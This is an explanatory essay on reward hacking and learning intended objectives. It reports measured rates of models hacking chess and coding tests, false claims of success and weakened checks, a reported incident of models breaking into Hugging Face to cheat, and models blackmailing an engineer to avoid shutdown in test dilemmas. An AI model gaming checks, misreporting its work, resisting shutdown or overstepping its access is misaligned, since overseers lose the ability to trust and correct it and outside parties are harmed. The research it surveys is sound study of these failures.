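Other evaluators use tasks that a model can't complete fairly. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs.

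The table also includes results that Rogero collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Other figures come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card (a report that accompanies a new model).

| Test | Model | What the rate counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess against Stockfish | o3 | Runs in which it hacked the game | 88% |
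| Early version of MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts in which it tried to hack | About 80% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Successful solutions that it had looked up | 63% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking, with no warning against it | 45.0% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking, with no warning against it | 37.5% |

The rates can't be compared across tests, because the tests count different things and some tasks can't be completed honestly. The rates also don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce examined coding sessions with real users and found frequent false claims of success and attempts to weaken checks. It rated nearly 2% as severe.

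Telling a model not to cheat helps only sometimes. On the impossible coding problems, an instruction against hacking lowered the hacking rate to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, a model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not reward hack" lowered the rate to 70%, but asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended raised it to 95%.

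Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored, and considered neither figure reliable.

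The most serious case Rogero describes was in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on tests. The models had already exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months. After that system crashed, OpenAI patched the weaknesses and continued training, and days later the models found another way in. Successful cheating earns reward, so models become more likely to cheat when training fails to catch it.

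### Whether stronger models cheat less

A stronger model should understand better what the user meant, and it can solve more tasks honestly. Several results support this. Mythos Preview hacked less than Opus 4.6 in all the comparisons above, and smaller models had larger gaps on *SpecBench*. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reports on a comparison in which the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised its reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion, though they tried only these two sizes.

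Other evaluations found that more capable models generally hacked more. An analysis by the coding company Cursor, which Rogero cites, found this tendency except among OpenAI's GPT models, and a benchmark called ImpossibleBench found it except among Claude models. Hacking may depend on how hard the task is for the model, which could explain the conflicting results. In a study by Thaman that Rogero also cites, models that did not hack on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions. A more capable model may therefore behave well on older tests because it can pass them without cheating.

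A better understanding of people's intentions does not remove a model's incentive to exploit flaws in its reward. A model that has learned to seek reward can use that understanding to predict what a grader will notice. In 72% of the hacking episodes in Thaman's study, the model wrote out a rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

### The argument from faces

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the risks of AI, gives a more general reason for optimism. Human faces are complicated, and nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like one. Yet image generators learned from photographs to produce convincing faces, without leaving out anything essential, such as noses. Human values are complicated too, so perhaps machines can learn them equally well. If a learned objective omitted nothing, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would not apply to it.

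One reply is that a system can represent what people want without being driven by it. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly without trying to fulfil them. In the two-weight model, the camera that mixed both cues had the information it needed to tell staff from strangers, but skin colour still determined whether the door opened.

An older dispute concerned the same distinction. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and to value it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that a superintelligent machine might then fill space with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a machine that capable would not mistake the smiley faces for happy people. But a machine could recognise the difference and still pursue the smiley faces if its training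 had led it to value them.

Grace's argument still has some force despite this reply. If nobody could convey an idea like "what people want" through examples, developers would have nothing suitable to train a system towards. Current models make that obstacle look much smaller than it did twenty years ago. The remaining dispute is over whether developers can make a system act on its understanding of people's wishes while training can still change its goals.

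Another reply is that a learned model of faces may work well on ordinary pictures but fail when something optimises against it. An image generator produces typical faces, but a search for the picture that a face detector scores highest may end with something no person would recognise as a face. Gao and colleagues point out that researchers have found *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to fool a network, for all kinds of neural networks.

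The two-weight camera has a weakness of this kind. After long training it was right about everyone, but a lamp that tripled the colour signal still made it lock out dark-skinned staff. A light-skinned stranger could get in by bringing such a lamp, though ordinary visitors would never have revealed the weakness.

Defenders of Grace's argument can say that a useful system doesn't need to withstand unlimited optimisation. Gao and colleagues' results partly support them, since moderate optimisation did improve the true reward. Whether this defence works for a given system depends on how hard the system searches. An image generator that draws one typical face puts little pressure on its learned concept of a face. A coding agent that tries one exploit after another until the tests pass searches much harder, more like the stranger with 10,000 pictures.

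## Ways to make a model learn what was meant

The stranger with 10,000 pictures exploits whatever mistakes training left in the camera. The biggest is its reliance on skin colour, and to remove it the installer needs information that the original photographs lacked. That information can come from new photographs, a person's answer to a question, or tests of requirements that were not used in training. If the system understands language, the information can also come from an explanation.

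### Training for the group with the most errors

Suppose the installer adds the missing visitors in proportion to how often they come to the door, so that every 100 photographs include 4 of dark-skinned employees and 6 of light-skinned strangers. A camera that relies on skin colour gets those 10 wrong. A camera that recognises faces, but not yet very well, might get 12% of each group wrong. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can favour the skin-colour camera.

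*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

minimise over f: max over g of E_g [ ℓ(f(X), Y′) ]

Here E_g is the average over the photographs in group g. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the skin-colour camera scores 1, because it refuses every dark-skinned employee. The mediocre face camera scores 0.12, which is much better because a lower loss means fewer mistakes.

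1. Name a cue that might mislead the model, such as skin colour.
2. Sort the training photographs into groups by cue and label. Two skin colours and two labels make four groups.
3. Train the model, giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss.
4. Keep the model from memorising the photographs, for example by stopping early.

The two-weight model shows why this can work. When exceptions made up 5% of the photographs, ordinary training took about 230 steps before face structure counted for more than colour. If training gives all four groups equal weight, the exceptions lower the colour weight exactly as much as the other photographs raise it. The colour weight therefore stays at zero, and the camera uses only face structure from the first step.

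Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tried the method on three tasks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The first was to tell water birds from land birds, again with backgrounds that usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird on land. The second was to tell whether a celebrity's hair was blond or dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. The third was to judge how two sentences relate, where words such as "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

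| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, group DRO stopped early | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO stopped early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Sentences | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

Without early stopping, group DRO made little or no difference on two of the tasks. A large network can memorise 56 pictures of water birds on land. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst, so group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce. But the network still makes mistakes on new pictures of such birds. Stopping training early prevents this, and on the two image tasks a much stronger penalty on large weights also worked.

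Early stopping is harmful without group DRO, as it was in the two-weight model. With ordinary training stopped early, the model classified only 6.7% of the worst group of birds correctly.

Models also lose more accuracy on new pictures from small groups. In one of the bird models, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and testing for the smallest group, but by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The added amount is ten times larger for a group of 100 photographs than for a group of 10,000, so training gives more weight to the smaller group.

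These results are old and come from networks that are small by current standards, but the method's main limitation doesn't depend on network size. Every training photograph needs a group label, so somebody has to know which groups matter. If the camera relies on the wall behind the visitor, sorting the photographs by skin colour may not help. A counterfactual test can confirm that a model relies on a particular cue, but somebody has to suspect that cue first.

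Listing every suspicious cue soon leaves few photographs in each group. Skin colour, hats, glasses and time of day, with two values each, make 32 groups when combined with the two labels. A collection of 3,200 photographs would average 100 per group, and some groups might be empty. Group DRO can also end up optimising for a group that no model could classify well. If the lens records dark skin too poorly to show a face, that group keeps the highest loss whatever the model learns, and training may reduce accuracy on the other groups for very little gain.

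### Asking which rule is right

A system that detected by itself that its photographs fit more than one rule could prompt a person to choose one. Armstrong and colleagues built the HappyFaces benchmark to test this ability. Each picture shows a face that is either smiling or not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written across it. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has HAPPY on it and every unsmiling face has SAD, so a classifier could label them all correctly from either the expression or the word.

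Group DRO cannot separate these rules, because the labelled pictures contain no smiling face marked SAD or unsmiling face marked HAPPY. But the benchmark also provides unlabelled pictures, some of which have these conflicting combinations. The system has to use them to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A person then labels a single conflicting picture, which determines the classifier to use for all pictures.

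One existing way to find both rules is to train two classifiers to fit the labelled pictures and to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled ones. This works best when about half the unlabelled pictures are conflicting. If only one in ten is, the two correct classifiers agree on 90% of the pictures, so training for independence moves the system away from them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore gave more credit to methods that need few conflicting pictures, and developed one themselves.

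Scores on the benchmark need careful interpretation, because a system can easily reach 75% by learning only to read the words. If it gives that answer for both tasks, it gets all of the words and half of the expressions right.

The firm could let the door camera record visitors for a week without labelling anyone. The system would find that "go by faces" and "go by skin colour" both fit the installer's photographs but give different answers for the newly hired dark-skinned engineer. It would then show her picture to the installer, whose answer, "admit", would eliminate the skin-colour rule.

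Producing a list of candidate rules that contains the right one is much harder than narrowing the list down. A well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the list, so ten answers could reduce a thousand rules to one. HappyFaces has two rules, and the researchers put both of them there. For a real camera, the list might include skin colour and the colour of the wall but not faces, and the installer's answer would then select one of two bad rules. If no dark-skinned employee came to the door that week, the system would have no picture that showed the difference between skin colour and faces.

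The benchmark's rules also forbid cropping each picture to only the face or only the word, because that would use a person's knowledge of the two cues, which the system is supposed to discover. An installer has no reason to avoid such tricks, and cropping out the wall is an easy way to stop a camera from relying on it.

### Staying uncertain about the objective

In HappyFaces, the system asks a question because its designers added a step for asking. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell proposes machines whose objective itself leads them to ask. The usual approach is to give a machine a fixed objective and let it do the rest. Russell thinks this is unworkable outside artificial settings such as chess, because stated objectives, like contracts, are rarely complete.

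Russell's alternative has three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its information about them ultimately comes from people's behaviour.

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a person and a robot who both try to maximise the same payoff, though in the basic version only the person knows what that payoff is. The robot assigns a probability to each possible payoff and updates these probabilities as the person acts. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the algorithm just observes the person, whereas in an assistance game the person knows that the robot is learning and may try to teach it.

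Suppose a more advanced door system has found both rules. It assigns a 95% probability that the firm wants it to go by faces and 5% that the firm wants it to go by skin colour. When the dark-skinned engineer arrives, letting her in is worth 1 if the firm means faces. If the firm means skin colour, she counts as a stranger, and letting her in is worth −99. Keeping the door shut is worth 0 in either case.

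| Choice | Calculation | Expected worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99 | −4.00 |
| Keep shut | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a guard who knows what the firm means | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 | 0.95 |

Asking is best because the guard will open the door only if the firm wants it opened. In general, if U is the uncertain value of an action, the expected value of asking someone who knows U is E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as high as the expected value of acting straight away, E[U], and the value of doing nothing, 0.

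The same argument applies to an off switch. A person who wants to switch the robot off probably knows something about the harm it is about to do, so the robot expects to lose nothing by letting them. Russell also cites a result that such a robot will generally avoid changing things whose value it does not know. The robot that carries boxes would then have a reason to walk around the vase even if nobody had mentioned vases.

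These results depend on several conditions. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking, even if its objective is wrong. The guard also has to be reliable. If the guard gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, asking is worth 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 99 = −0.23, so the system does better to keep the door shut without asking. And if the system assigns zero probability to the rule the firm really wants, no evidence will raise that probability.

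Uncertainty about its objective affects a machine's behaviour only if the machine can learn more. Russell points out that a machine that expects no further evidence behaves as if its fixed objective were the average of all the objectives it considers possible. Designers would also have to supply normative assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot come from observation alone.

So far the evidence for this approach is mainly theorems about simplified games. Russell lists open problems that matter for any real system, such as what a machine should do when it affects people who want different things, and how to keep it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

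### Testing on requirements held back from training

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose holding back whole requirements from training, as well as examples. They call their framework *Aligned-PAC learning*, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how well a model's performance on a sample carries over to new examples of the same kind.

A requirement has three parts: a loss function, a distribution of data and a threshold for acceptable loss. A firm might specify all three for its door.

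| Requirement | Loss | Data | Highest acceptable loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff can get in at night | Share of employees refused | Employees arriving after dark | 5% |
| New staff can get in | Share of employees refused | Employees in their first week | 5% |
| Printed photographs don't open the door | Share of attempts that succeed | Pictures of staff on paper | 1% |

The thresholds stop good results on one requirement from making up for bad results on another. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's main example, a self-driving car learns to imitate human drivers. A model can lower its average loss by predicting more accurately where people drive on a wide road, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. With a separate threshold for each requirement, better predictions on wide roads stop counting once they meet their threshold, and the model still has to meet the one for hazards.

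For a requirement on which the model's expected loss is r and the threshold is τ, the size of the violation is

violation = max(r − τ, 0)²

The *misalignment gap* G is the average violation over the whole family of requirements minus the average violation over the requirements used in training. Suppose the skin-colour camera meets all of its training requirements, so its average violation there is zero. In the whole family, one requirement in ten concerns dark-skinned employees or light-skinned strangers. The camera is always wrong about them, so its loss is 1 against a threshold of 0.05, and each violation is 0.95², or about 0.90. The gap is a tenth of that, about 0.09. A gap of zero would not by itself show that a camera meets the requirements, because the gap is also zero when the average violation is equally high in training and in the whole family.

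Nobody can test every requirement, so the gap has to come from a sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's first theorem gives a sample size that is large enough for the estimate to be within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester needs N fresh requirements and k examples for each, where

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

and both are rounded up. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, ln(4/0.05) is about 4.38, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. The tester also draws 3,506 times from the training requirements, with repeats allowed, and collects 10 new examples each time. That makes 70,120 examples, half of them for the training requirements.

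Testing many requirements averages out the luck of which ones the tester draws. Using ten examples for each requirement limits a different error. A model that exactly meets its threshold will by chance do slightly worse in some small samples and slightly better in others. The worse samples count as violations, but the better ones count as zero, so they don't offset the worse ones. With ten examples per requirement, this raises the average violation by at most 0.025.

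With an error of 0.1, the skin-colour camera's gap of 0.09 could produce an estimate anywhere from −0.01 to 0.19, so the test could not reliably distinguish that camera from one with no gap. By the same formula, reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. The paper also gives an estimator whose required number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and proves that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

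A simpler test in the same paper is more practical for an installer. It is meant to show that the model misses at most a small share of requirements by more than a chosen margin. The tester draws requirements at random and accepts the model only if it passes every one. To show with 95% confidence that the camera misses no more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1, the tester needs 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples in total. The skin-colour camera fails one requirement in ten, so its chance of passing all 60 is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. However, a camera that only just meets its requirements may fail by bad luck.

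Both tests assume that the tester draws the requirements independently from a family that represents what the controller wants. If no requirement covered dark-skinned employees or light-skinned strangers, the skin-colour camera could pass them all with a gap of zero. Adding thousands of near-copies of "staff can get in at night" would not expose the problem. The model also has to be final before the test begins, so an installer who uses the failures to improve the camera needs fresh requirements to test it again.

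The main attraction of the approach is that people can usually list many specific requirements more easily than they can write one complete objective. But the list can have gaps for the same reasons a contract can. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but note that the agent might share blind spots with the model under test.

The theorems on testing don't cover how to train a model that passes. To meet the training requirements, the paper offers *proxy-boosting*, a method closely related to group DRO. The developer trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements it violates, trains another model with the new weights, and repeats. In use, the system picks one of these models at random for each case. The paper leaves open how many requirements a model has to learn from before it will meet others it has not seen.

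The method is guaranteed to work if a single model could meet all the requirements with room to spare, and if each round of training gets close enough to the best possible result for that round's weights. For 20 requirements, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, the paper's formula gives about 19,300 rounds, each of which trains a model. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the paper includes no experiments. The guarantee also covers only the average over the random choice of model, so the same engineer might be let in one day and refused the next.

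### Teaching reasons as well as answers

Unlike the door camera, a language model can learn from an explanation. Anthropic has tested whether explanations improve a model's behaviour in situations that differ from those in its training.

In 2025 the company had found that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a firm's email reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and some models blackmailed him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this kind of thing. They measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

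| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it behaves well and discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To produce answers with reasons, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within society's rules, then deleted the instructions before training on the answers. The model did the right thing in both sets of about 30 million tokens, but training on the answers that explained why was much more effective. The result was similar when they cut every set to the same 8,000 conversations, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

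The advice data look least like the tests. In this data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model gives thoughtful advice but takes no action itself and faces no threat. Even so, 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas very similar to the tests.

It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so the advice format alone achieves little. But rewriting an answer can change its conclusion, tone and reasons, and this experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

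Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. Of the experimental models compared, the one trained on advice did best overall in separate automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in the audits. This is risky for a developer, because the tests can no longer reveal a problem that remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

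Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in the training data. Safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so a model acting on its own with tools fell back on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction, about how AIs behave. As evidence, they found that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

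They therefore also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but a large collection of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Making the training more varied by adding tool descriptions to chat-based tasks also slightly improved behaviour in the tests, even though the tasks didn't require the tools.

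Others have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about AIs before its main training in reasoning. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic tests of chats and agents, whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AIs made no substantial difference. The later training may explain why Anthropic's results were different, because its reinforcement learning used tasks that targeted harmful behaviour, which would reinforce the lessons of the documents. Differences between the documents or the models could also explain it.

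Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is also cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results on advice, because Lindsey is describing what usually happens, and Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many datasets, also reported that the obvious ones generalised badly. Still, a method chosen because it did well on a few tests may do less well elsewhere.

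In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to fix. The results provide little evidence about failures that nobody has yet described.

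A model can also learn to give good reasons without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on explanations written for the user, with its private reasoning turned off. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5. Checking which reasons a model acts on is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

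Kutasov and colleagues do not expect explanations to be enough if the rest of training rewards something else, such as cheating on coding tests. They conclude that developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution, and that their own methods do not do this.
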